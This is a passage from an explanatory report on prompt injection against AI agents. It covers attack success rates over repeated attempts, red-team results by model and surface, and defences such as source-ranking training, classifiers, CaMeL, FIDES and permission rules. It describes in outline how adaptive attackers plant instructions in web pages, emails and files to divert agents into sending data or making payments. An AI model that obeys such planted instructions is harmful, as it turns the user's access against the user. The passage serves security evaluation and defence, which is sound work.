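Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, and no attempt affects another. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

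P(at least one success in *k* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 0.5%, the Arena rate for Opus 4.5, the chance passes one half at the 139th attempt.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 can be used to test this formula. They appear in the model's February 2026 system card, the report on abilities and safety tests that a developer publishes with a model's release. Anthropic used Shade, an adaptive attacker from Gray Swan, against agents operating a computer through its screen. With no safeguards, and with the model reasoning at length before it acted, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt. With 200 attempts at each goal, the attacker achieved 78.6% of the goals at least once.

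For a single-attempt success rate of 17.8%, the formula predicts 32% after two attempts, 79% after eight and effectively 100% after 200. The real attacker needed up to 200 attempts to reach the rate predicted after eight, even though it could learn from its failures, which should have made it faster.

The formula goes wrong because it uses one *p* for every scenario. Suppose attacks on ten scenarios succeed 20% of the time on average. If each scenario has a 20% chance of being breached at every attempt, about nine will have been breached after ten attempts. If two are always breached and eight never are, the average is still 20% at one attempt, but it stays there however many attempts are made. Opus 4.6 is somewhere in between, since some scenarios are breached quickly and others withstand a great many attempts. All the 200-attempt percentages in this test are multiples of one-fourteenth,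 so there were probably 14 goals, of which attackers achieved 11 against Opus 4.6.

CAISI's older results show the same pattern. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate across the five attack goals from 57% to 80%, whereas the formula gives 82% after only two attempts.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, worked out a better formula for jailbreaks. They let *p* vary from case to case along a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities. For a large number of attempts *N*, the success rate then comes to about

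1 − *C* × *N*^(−α)

where *C* and α depend on the fitted curve. When many cases are nearly impossible, α is small and the rate climbs slowly. From 100 attempts per case, they predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. Their attempts are independent draws, so the method may not carry over to an attacker who learns along the way.

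Since rates climb at different speeds, the number of attempts can change which model looks better, or whether a new model looks like an improvement at all. These are Anthropic's computer-use results without safeguards:

| Model and reasoning mode | 1 attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.5, extended thinking | 28.0% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, standard | 20.0% | 85.7% |
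| Sonnet 4.5, standard | 19.0% | 92.9% |

With extended thinking, Opus 4.6 resists attacks clearly better than Opus 4.5 when the attacker gets one attempt, but no better when the attacker gets 200. In standard mode, Sonnet 4.5 does slightly better than Opus 4.6 at one attempt and worse at 200, though the difference at 200 is only one goal out of 14. Anthropic expects attacks to succeed less often in real use, because the test scenarios were simple and the agent could always come across the injection.

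### What a reported success rate has to state

A report should give the number of attempts allowed, preferably with results for several different numbers of attempts. The realistic number depends on the product. Damianakis and Psounis point out that an attacker who repeatedly emails one person risks discovery with each failure. A message planted on a popular web page gives the attacker a new attempt every time another agent reads it.

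Reports should also state what the attacker knew about the defence, and whether the attacker could see the user's request, the agent's replies or the model's internal workings. When Nasr and colleagues attacked a defence called MELON without using any knowledge of how it worked, they succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% when they used full knowledge of its design.

An attacker's skill is harder to quantify, but it can matter more than any other part of the test. For consistency with its older results, Anthropic also ran Opus 4.6 against an earlier, weaker version of Shade. When Opus 4.6 used extended thinking and had no safeguards, the weaker version succeeded in 0% of cases even with 200 attempts, while the stronger one reached 78.6%. Evaluators can at least name the attacker, state whether people took part, and list the kinds of attack tried. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in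 which Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios but only 36% when the attacker concentrated on one kind of attack, so the general attacker had evidently not made full use of that kind.

Finally, a success rate needs a stated unit of counting, because the same attacks can produce very different rates. In the 2025 competition, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, but the published average of 12.7% is based on user sessions. Arena participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, so their 8,648 successes are 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, but at least one succeeded in 13 (35%) of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results.

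## How resistant are current models and products?

The most resistant models of 2026 ignore nearly all injected instructions when an attacker has only one attempt. An attacker with many attempts still succeeds in some scenarios, and the number of those scenarios depends on the model, the kind of work and the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, has detailed figures for coding, browsing and operating a computer through its screen, with safeguards on and off.

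Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. According to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), it performed about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, cheap model, came out in October. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that it largely matches the company's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but is less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark.

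### Results by model and surface

The table shows the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once within the attempts allowed. The models in the July rows used extended thinking, meaning they reasoned at length before acting. The safeguards in the "safeguards on" column are classifiers that Anthropic calls probes, except in the browser, where they are a stronger set called auto mode. The February figures come from VentureBeat's coverage of the Opus 4.6 system card.

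| Model | Published | Surface | Attempts | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | Coding | 200 | 13 of 40 (33%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Sonnet 5 | July 2026 | Coding | 200 | 7 of 40 (18%) | 5 of 40 (13%) |
| Mythos 5 | July 2026 | Coding | 200 | 8 of 40 (20%) | 11 of 40 (28%) |
| Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | Coding | 200 | 23 of 40 (58%) | 15 of 40 (38%) |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | Computer use | 200 | 1 of 14 (7%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |
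| Sonnet 5 | July 2026 | Computer use | 200 | 4 of 14 (29%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Mythos 5 | July 2026 | Computer use | 200 | 4 of 14 (29%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | Computer use | 200 | 7 of 14 (50%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | Browser | 10 | 11 of 129 (9%) | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | July 2026 | Browser | 10 | 9 of 129 (7%) | 0 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | July 2026 | Browser | 10 | 71 of 129 (55%) | 0 of 129 |
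| Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | Browser | 10 | 81 of 129 (63%) | 1 of 129 (0.8%) |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | Mixed (Gray Swan) | 15 | 2.0% | – |
| Mythos 5 | July 2026 | Mixed (Gray Swan) | 15 | 2.6% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | Mixed (Gray Swan) | 15 | 5.5% | – |
| Sonnet 5 | July 2026 | Mixed (Gray Swan) | 15 | 5.9% | – |
| Muse Spark | July 2026 | Mixed (Gray Swan) | 15 | 16.5% (setting unknown) | – |
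| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Mixed (Gray Swan) | 15 | 20.0% (setting unknown) | – |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Computer use | 200 | 79% | 57% |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Coding | 200 | 0% | – |

Mythos 5 is a restricted model, but its results are a fair guide to Claude Fable 5, which anyone can use. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards against misuse.

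No model in the table is the most resistant on every test. Of the models in the July rows, Sonnet 5 is the most resistant in coding and in the browser when safeguards are off, but on the Gray Swan benchmark attackers succeed against it about three times as often as they do against Opus 5. Mythos 5 comes second on that benchmark, but attackers breached it in more than half of the browser scenarios. Someone choosing a model for a browser agent would therefore learn little from its Gray Swan score.

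The share of individual attempts that succeed is much lower than the share of scenarios breached. In coding, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.56% of 8,000 attempts, or about 45 times, across 13 scenarios. In computer use, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded, and all of those successes (about 15) came in one of the 14 scenarios. About one in 13 attempts succeeded in that scenario, so the 0.54% average understates how vulnerable Opus 5 was there.

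Opus 5 is clearly more resistant than Opus 4.8, although the coding results may exaggerate the difference. For the coding test, Anthropic used an attacker that had practised on an earlier set of models. If that set included Opus 4.8, the attacker had learned its weaknesses but not those of Opus 5. In the computer-use test, the attacker practised directly on the test cases, and still only 0.54% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5, compared with 7.14% against Opus 4.8. In the browser test, 3.7% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8.

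Extended thinking had no consistent effect. It lowered the rate for Opus 4.8 in coding from 17.4% of attempts to 7.0%, but in the browser the rate was higher with thinking (31.5%) than without (17.8%).

### Training the model to rank its sources

With all safeguards off, Opus 5 resisted prompt injection better than Opus 4.8, so at least part of the improvement is in the model itself. Anthropic had earlier credited Opus 4.5's gains to both the model and the safeguards around it, and called prompt injection "far from a solved problem".

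One kind of training teaches a model to rank instructions by where they came from. The harness marks each part of the input as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and the trainers create cases in which these parts conflict. For example, the user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains an order to make a payment. Training rewards the model for writing the summary and not making the payment. After many such examples, the model tends to treat whatever a tool returns as information, even if it is phrased as a command.

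Developers can get some of this effect without retraining the model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a Microsoft technique called spotlighting, which sets untrusted input apart from the rest of the prompt. With either retraining or spotlighting, the model has only a learned tendency to keep the two separate.

Ranking instruction sources works best when their instructions openly conflict, and helps less when the planted text looks like a detail of the user's task. When GPT-5 failed in the INFUSE tests of coding agents, it was often because it treated planted instructions as part of the job. The user had told it to complete the job, so following the instructions in the file did not appear to conflict with the user's request.

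Training also needs a supply of new attacks, because a model trained only on old ones may just learn to recognise their wording. Developers can generate them with an attacker model, which writes an injection and plants it in a simulated environment. The target model then works on an ordinary task there, and a program checks whether the attack succeeded. Successful attacks become training examples for the target. The attacker is also trained on the results, so the attacks keep changing as the target improves.

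With this method, the target learns to resist the attacks that its opponent in training can come up with, so an attacker with other ideas may do much better, as Nasr and colleagues did against MetaSecAlign. A test that resembles the training too closely will miss this weakness. Anthropic kept its 129 browser environments out of training, which makes the browser results more convincing.

Resisting injections and refusing malicious users are also separate skills. Of the models Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often, even though it matched or beat Opus 5 on the injection tests. Conversely, Haiku 5.5 refused about 82.6% of harmful requests in computer use, more than Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5, but Pogorelec notes that graphical computer use accounted for most of its remaining weakness on the Gray Swan benchmark. Refusing a malicious user requires recognising that a request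 is harmful, but an injected request can sound harmless, so the model must instead recognise that it came from someone with no right to make it.

### Classifiers around the model

Anthropic runs two kinds of classifier alongside its models. Probes inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. Auto mode combines the probes with a second classifier that blocks the model's tool calls if they look dangerous. In the email assistant example, a probe might flag the stranger's message when the assistant opens it. If the probe missed it, the second classifier could still block the call that forwards the user's mail.

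Probes alone cut the share of successful attempts against Opus 4.8 by about 70% in coding (from 7.03% to 2.09%) but by only 28% in computer use (from 7.14% to 5.11%). In a few rows of the table, attackers breached more scenarios with probes on. This probably reflects variation between runs rather than weaker models, since one success in 200 attempts is enough to count a scenario as breached. For Opus 5 in computer use without extended thinking, the share of successful attempts also rose slightly with probes on, from 0.39% to 0.43%, which Anthropic treats as noise because it amounts to one extra success in 2,800 attempts.

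Auto mode made a much larger difference in the browser. Without safeguards, about 406 of 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, but only one succeeded with auto mode on. Mythos 5 was almost as vulnerable without safeguards, and no attacks succeeded against it with auto mode on. These results are more informative about the product than about the model, because with auto mode on, the test can hardly distinguish a model that resists browser attacks well from one that resists them badly.

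Anthropic argues that the two layers fail independently, since one acts on incoming data and the other on outgoing actions. If so, their miss rates multiply, and two classifiers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%. But some attacks may be hard for both to detect, such as a message that resembles normal business correspondence and asks for an action the agent often takes. The combined miss rate could then be closer to 10% than to 1%. Anthropic published no separate miss rates for the two layers, so the browser results don't show how independent they are.

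The injection results also don't include measurements of utility, such as how often auto mode blocks a legitimate action or how many ordinary browser tasks an agent completes with it on. Other defences have reduced the attack success rate to zero by making the agent much less useful. Nothing in particular suggests that auto mode does this, but a buyer would want these measurements.

### What a zero in 129 scenarios allows

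With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in a browser test of 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. The result got enthusiastic coverage, including The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. It is good news, but in a test of that size the true success rate could still be above zero.

Suppose attackers can breach a share *p* of all scenarios of this kind. If the scenarios are independent, the chance that a test of *n* scenarios finds no breach is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

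(1 − *p*)^129 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 2.3%

If the true rate were higher than 2.3%, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 129 scenarios. Any lower rate, including zero, is compatible with the test. A shortcut for this calculation is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit at about 3/*n* after no successes in *n* trials, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Here 3/129 is also 2.3%, or about one scenario in 43.

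The same method gives an upper limit of about 3.6% for Opus 4.8, which had one breach in 129. So the data do not show that Opus 5 is safer than Opus 4.8 once auto mode is on, although it may well be. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 scenarios without a breach.

Ten attempts on the same scenario are not ten independent trials, so counting all 1,290 attempts would wrongly lower the limit to 0.23%. The computer-use results show how strongly successes can cluster, since all of the successful attacks against Opus 5 came in one scenario out of 14. The runs without extended thinking also had no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, but adding them doesn't justify a lower limit because the scenarios are the same.

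The 2.3% limit has other assumptions behind it:

- The test scenarios resemble a random sample of the situations to which someone wants to apply the result. Anthropic curated its environments and chose them so that the agent always sees the attack. This makes the test harder than ordinary browsing, where most pages contain no attack, but it doesn't guarantee that every kind of hostile page is represented.
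- Future attackers are no better than the professional red-teamers whose attacks Anthropic used, and get no more than ten attempts. The limit says nothing about a stronger attacker or a more patient one.
- The product stays the same. A new model, tool or classifier setting needs a new test.

The second assumption is the most doubtful. Anthropic says its adaptive attackers refine their attacks by interacting with the model, which doesn't necessarily mean they refine them to get past the classifiers.

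Another estimate is far below 2.3%. Auto mode let through about one in 406 of the attacks that would have beaten Opus 4.8. If it let through the same fraction of those that beat Opus 5, which succeed in 3.7% of attempts, about one attempt in 11,000 would get past both. This is a rough guess based on a single success. It also assumes that attacks good enough to beat Opus 5 are no better than others at beating auto mode. That may be wrong, since the weaker attacks have already been filtered out. The true rate could easily be far below the rule-of-three limit, but this test can't prove it.

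PYMNTS quotes an earlier attack success rate of 1% against an adaptive attacker and describes it as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". At that rate, a message planted on a popular page would compromise about 100 of the first 10,000 agents that read it.

### Why figures from different companies can't be ranked

Two developers' attack success rates for computer use can measure very different things, because each developer chooses its own scenarios, harness, safeguards and number of attempts. A company's attacker is also usually best at finding weaknesses in the models it has practised on.

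Even figures from one company may not be comparable over time. In February, according to VentureBeat, attacks on Opus 4.6 in coding had a 0% success rate after 200 attempts without safeguards. In July, attackers breached the newer Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 coding scenarios. A stronger attacker is a more likely explanation than a much less secure model, because Anthropic had already found that an older version of its attack tool scored zero on tests where a newer one usually succeeded.

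The results for computer use are more encouraging. Attackers breached 79% of scenarios against Opus 4.6, 50% against Opus 4.8 and 7% against Opus 5, all without safeguards and with up to 200 attempts. The improvement is probably real, since a stronger attacker in July would have raised the later rates. But each rate seems to be based on 14 scenarios, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

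The Gray Swan benchmark gives the fairest comparison between companies in these results, because every model faces the same attacks. Gray Swan built it with AISI, CAISI and several developers, following the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Participants attacked frontier models in 28 new scenarios, and the testers kept 1,130 attacks that worked on several models. Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 20.0%, about the same as its predecessor GPT-5.5 (20.8%), while GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna reached 30.4% and 43.9%.

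Anthropic tested its own models without safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include some. Any such safeguards would have helped Claude's competitors, so they can't explain its lead. The choice of attacks matters more. A model that took part in the contest faces attacks that people developed while seeing its responses, and Anthropic says its result for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable for this reason. The 15 attempts are also 15 attacks from an existing collection, which nobody rewrote after they failed against Opus 5. The tenfold gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is good evidence about attacks of this kind, but a determined attacker working on each model separately might find a smaller or larger gap.

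Benchmarks of this sort also become less useful as models improve. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, on which attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Those figures aren't comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5 because the attacks and scenarios differ. Anthropic has since retired another benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, after several successive Claude models scored so well that it no longer distinguished them from each other or from competing models.

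A lack of published figures makes comparison even harder. When Anthropic released the Opus 4.6 system card in February, VentureBeat presented the company as the only developer publishing numbers in this form. A company that publishes nothing may look safer than one that reports a 50% breach rate.

Anthropic's own results also have gaps. Anthropic doesn't break them down by the attacker's goal, so stealing private data counts the same as any other harmful action. For the browser, it reports results with no safeguards and with auto mode. Claude Cowork, the product in which the tests ran, always runs the probes but not always auto mode, so neither result covers people who use it with the probes alone. For Opus 5, the rate with only the probes presumably lies between 3.7% and zero. For earlier models, Anthropic also published results from a live bug bounty, in which participants attacked the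 latest model directly. It was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published the system card, so the July figures include no such test.

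## Can an agent's design limit what an injection can do?

Training and classifiers make an injection less likely to mislead the model, but an attacker who fails can usually try again. Some designers therefore assume that the model will sometimes follow injected instructions, and build the rest of the agent to limit what those instructions can do. Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because attackers look for the few attacks that get through. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025.

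### Sending Bob a document

CaMeL builds on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, in which a privileged language model plans the tool calls but never reads outside content, which is left to a quarantined model with no tools. CaMeL adds an interpreter, a program that runs the plan, records where each piece of data came from and checks tool calls against rules.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

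1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the notes, extract the document's name, extract Bob's address, fetch the document, send it. The model hasn't seen the notes, so nothing in them can affect the program.
2. The interpreter fetches the notes and labels them with their source and the people allowed to read them.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns a name and an address. Both inherit the notes' labels.
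4. The interpreter fetches the document, which has its own labels.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a piece of code that inspects the tool call and the labels on its inputs. A simple policy for email allows only trusted recipients. If the address isn't trusted, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user.

Suppose an attacker has planted text in the notes. If the text is an instruction to delete the user's files, no files are deleted, because the program has no step that deletes files and the quarantined model can't call tools. The attacker might instead get the quarantined model to return a different address for Bob. The dual LLM pattern alone would not stop this, since sending the document is part of the plan. CaMeL stops it at step 5, because the address came from an untrusted file.

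But Bob's real address comes from the same file, so CaMeL also has to interrupt the legitimate request unless that address is already trusted under the user's policy.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the main guarantee as control-flow integrity. This means that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can determine which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, but can't add new ones. The interpreter also enforces any policies written for the tools.

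The data can still be false despite the guarantee. For example, text on a web page can make the quarantined model return a false summary of the page. The guarantee holds only if the user's request and the tools are trustworthy. CaMeL would not have protected the Anthropic employee who pasted in a prepared prompt, and it isn't designed to stop attacks that arrive through a tool's description.

The guarantee also does not extend automatically to several agents working together. When one agent delegates part of a job to another, the second treats the message as its user's request, even if the message contains text from an untrusted source. Peters-Gill and colleagues split AgentDojo's tools among specialist agents and tested five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent ran it. In every attack that still succeeded, untrusted text had become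 another agent's instructions. No attacks succeeded once the interpreter forced agents to pass instructions and outside data separately.

The guarantee also depends on the interpreter tracking every label correctly. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found cases where CaMeL's interpreter fails to do this, and they note that CaMeL has no formal proof of security. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, which has features that make programs hard to analyse in advance. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents, with computer-checked proofs that its interpreter tracks labels correctly.

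### The cost in completed tasks

Three groups have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo without attacks. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) tested it in *CaMeLoT* while developing an extension. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares an adapted version with a rival design, and Garby and colleagues compared CaMeL with their own agent, Randori.

| Source | Tasks | Completed with CaMeL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
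| Nikolaou and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | All 97 | 49 (51%) | – |
| *SecureClaw* | All 97 | 29 (30%) | 59 (61%) with SecureClaw |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Banking, 16 tasks run three times | 18 of 48 (38%) | 32 of 48 (67%) with CaMeL's policies off |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5 | Banking, 16 tasks run three times | 18 of 48 (38%) | 34 of 48 (71%) with CaMeL's policies off |

The exact figures deserve some caution because all three groups were promoting their own designs, and their models and set-ups differed. Still, CaMeL completed about half of the tasks at best. *Kairos* (2026), which presents another rival design, also reports that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks in its tests.

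In the test by Nikolaou and colleagues, 22 of the 48 unfinished tasks failed because the planner's plan didn't do what the user wanted, which a stronger model might fix. In most of the other 26, CaMeL's policies blocked the plan. A stronger model can't do much about that if the task requires something the policies forbid. In the banking tests, two different models each completed 18 runs with policies on.

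Even with no policies, CaMeL makes agents less useful because they must plan before seeing any data. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional work. The success rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The loss from planning first will therefore probably shrink as models improve.

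AgentDojo is a weak test of how much the policies add to security. Garby and colleagues found that 97 of the 144 banking attacks needed tool calls that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so a fixed plan should normally block them without any policy. Across the two models, five attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs with policies off, and none succeeded in 588 with policies on. That is a small gain for such a large loss of utility, but the benchmark's attackers didn't adapt to CaMeL. Policies would matter more against an attacker who guessed the plan and altered the data it used.

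### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL uses information-flow control, an established security technique that labels data, carries the labels through every computation and checks them before any consequential action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, Microsoft's version.

FIDES uses integrity labels, which mark data as trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality labels, which list who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one file and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both. If either file is untrusted, so is the summary.

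FIDES then applies two basic policies. An agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data led to the decision, and it may send data only to people allowed to read it. The second policy can help even when there is no attacker. It could have stopped the email assistant that forwarded a confidential price discussion to a supplier, if the discussion had been labelled correctly.

Unlike CaMeL, FIDES plans one step at a time. It hides untrusted data from the planning model by replacing it with a placeholder. The planner can open the placeholder, but everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted. The planner can also have a quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question about the hidden data, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A policy may treat the answer as safe because an attacker can't fit an instruction into a yes or no.

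The formal confidentiality guarantee covers only direct flows of data. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the private data that led to those calls.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. Without attacks, the completion rates were:

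| Setting | Tasks whose steps depend on the data | Ordinary agent | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 5% | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10% | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 44% | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 43% | 93.3% | 47.6% |

The largest losses were in banking and Slack, where the agent often has to read something before deciding what to do next. Travel has few such tasks, and the problem there was mostly GPT-4o's poor handling of placeholders. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before answering, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

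Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect because they normally look at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out every branch in advance. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. They report keeping up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, when the agent gets five attempts per task. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent completed 62 of 109 tasks at least once, but only 31 on the first attempt.

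Policies are also hard to write for such an agent, because a click can mean anything from closing a window to making a payment. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes ceLLMate, a partial solution for browsers. It checks the messages the browser sends to a website, which show what the agent is doing more clearly than the clicks do.

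### Simpler patterns and permission rules

Many agents don't need an interpreter that tracks labels. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that proposes constraining agents to "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". For example, a support assistant that can only choose among ten approved replies can't send anyone's files to a stranger, whatever a customer writes to it.

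However, a limit that is too crude can remove most of an agent's usefulness. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports tests of AgentDojo's tool filter, which has the agent pick its tools in advance, on the banking tasks with DeepSeek-chat. The filter cut attack success from 4.3% to zero, but also cut utility from 86.6% to 25.0%.

Even simpler rules depend only on what the agent has permission to do. In June 2025, Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, find something secret and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents this attack. The email assistant has all three, and a list of approved recipients restricts whom it can contact.

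Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts, also covers Meta's Agents Rule of Two. The rule says that an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrusted input
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems
- it can change things or communicate externally

If a job needs all three, a person should supervise the agent. The third property is broader than in the trifecta, because it includes actions such as deleting a file or making a purchase.

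Both rules are easy to check before deployment, and neither depends on the model's judgement. But they are coarse, because most useful assistants need all three properties, and having only two doesn't make an agent safe. An agent with no private data could still post an attacker's message on a public website. The trifecta doesn't cover that case because it is about data theft, and the Rule of Two would let the agent run unsupervised.

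### Counting the approvals an agent needs

Kolluri and colleagues define autonomy as the share of consequential actions an agent can take without human approval while preserving security. They don't report that share directly. They propose counting the tasks an agent completes with at most *k* approvals, and alongside the completion rates they report the approval load, the total number of approvals needed across all the tasks the agent completes.

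They also built an agent, Prudentia, to do well on these measures. It runs on FIDES, but the planner is told what the policies are and can plan around them. It can also ask the user to approve a piece of data rather than each action based on it. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. These are the AgentDojo results with GPT-5:

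| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Approval load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The first two rows give a rough estimate of autonomy as originally defined. The ordinary agent asked before all 52.0 consequential actions. With labels and policies, it asked 40.4 times and completed the same share of tasks, so about 22% of those actions needed no approval. Prudentia did far better. It completed slightly more tasks on its own than the ordinary agent did with unlimited help.

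On WASP's copies of GitLab and Reddit, attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site, but never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia also needed no approvals, while the ordinary agent needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7. WASP suits Prudentia's design unusually well because the user only ever asks the agent to post a comment or upvote something, which it can do without reading what strangers have written.

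The approval load counts only completed tasks, so an agent can lower its load by failing more often. With GPT-4o, FIDES had a load of 7.8 and Prudentia 23.8, but FIDES also completed fewer tasks (56.3% against 61.4%). Prudentia also cost more than the ordinary agent with labels, at 3.9 to 6.3 cents per task with GPT-4o compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents.

The AgentDojo runs contained no attacks, and Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would approve legitimate actions and reject harmful ones. The claim that security is preserved therefore depends on the policies and on that assumption. Fewer approval requests might make the assumption more realistic, since people who see them constantly tend to stop reading them.

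### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to these designs is that they make agents less useful. Designers reply that better models lose less usefulness, and the results from AssetOpsBench and Prudentia support them. But some tasks are incompatible with strict policies however good the model is. Garby and colleagues let their agent mark chosen data as acceptable when it writes its plan, before it has read anything from outside. Using Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs with this ability and 30 without it. The extra completions come from relaxing the policy in selected places, so the agent is less strictly protected there.

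A second difficulty is writing the policies. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users must specify and maintain them, and Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can. Christodorescu and colleagues explain why permissions are harder to set for agents than for phone apps. An app's developer can list the permissions it needs because its purpose is fixed, whereas an agent's needs change with every request. An agent asked to comment on a particular GitLab issue needs access to that issue's comment box and nothing else. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs write access, and it may already have read untrusted text by the time it has to work out its new permissions.

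Small mistakes in a policy can leave serious gaps. *The Same Zero* describes a rule that checked where data was going but missed some of the recipient fields in AgentDojo's email tool, so the interpreter could enforce the rule perfectly and still let a message through. Willison hopes that well-chosen defaults and a clear interface will spare users most of the work of writing policies. Defaults seem realistic for common actions such as email and payments, but less so for a company's own tools, which only the company knows well enough to write rules for.

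Finally, an attacker can do harm through actions the policy allows. Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. Both failures came from the same case, in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill as instructed in a file that the attacker had changed. CaMeL's designers consider this kind of attack out of scope. Garby and colleagues found that similar cases remained in four independently built systems, and suggest that they mark a limit of information-flow control itself. Its labels show that the payment details came from an untrusted file, but not whether they are correct, so a strict policy blocks genuine bills as well as fake ones.

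Foerster and colleagues reply that the attacker is still confined to actions already in the plan, which the user can inspect before it runs. This limit is strong when the plan involves only reading and summarising, but much weaker when it includes a payment whose recipient and amount come from a file.

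## How are sandboxes tested against the agents inside them?

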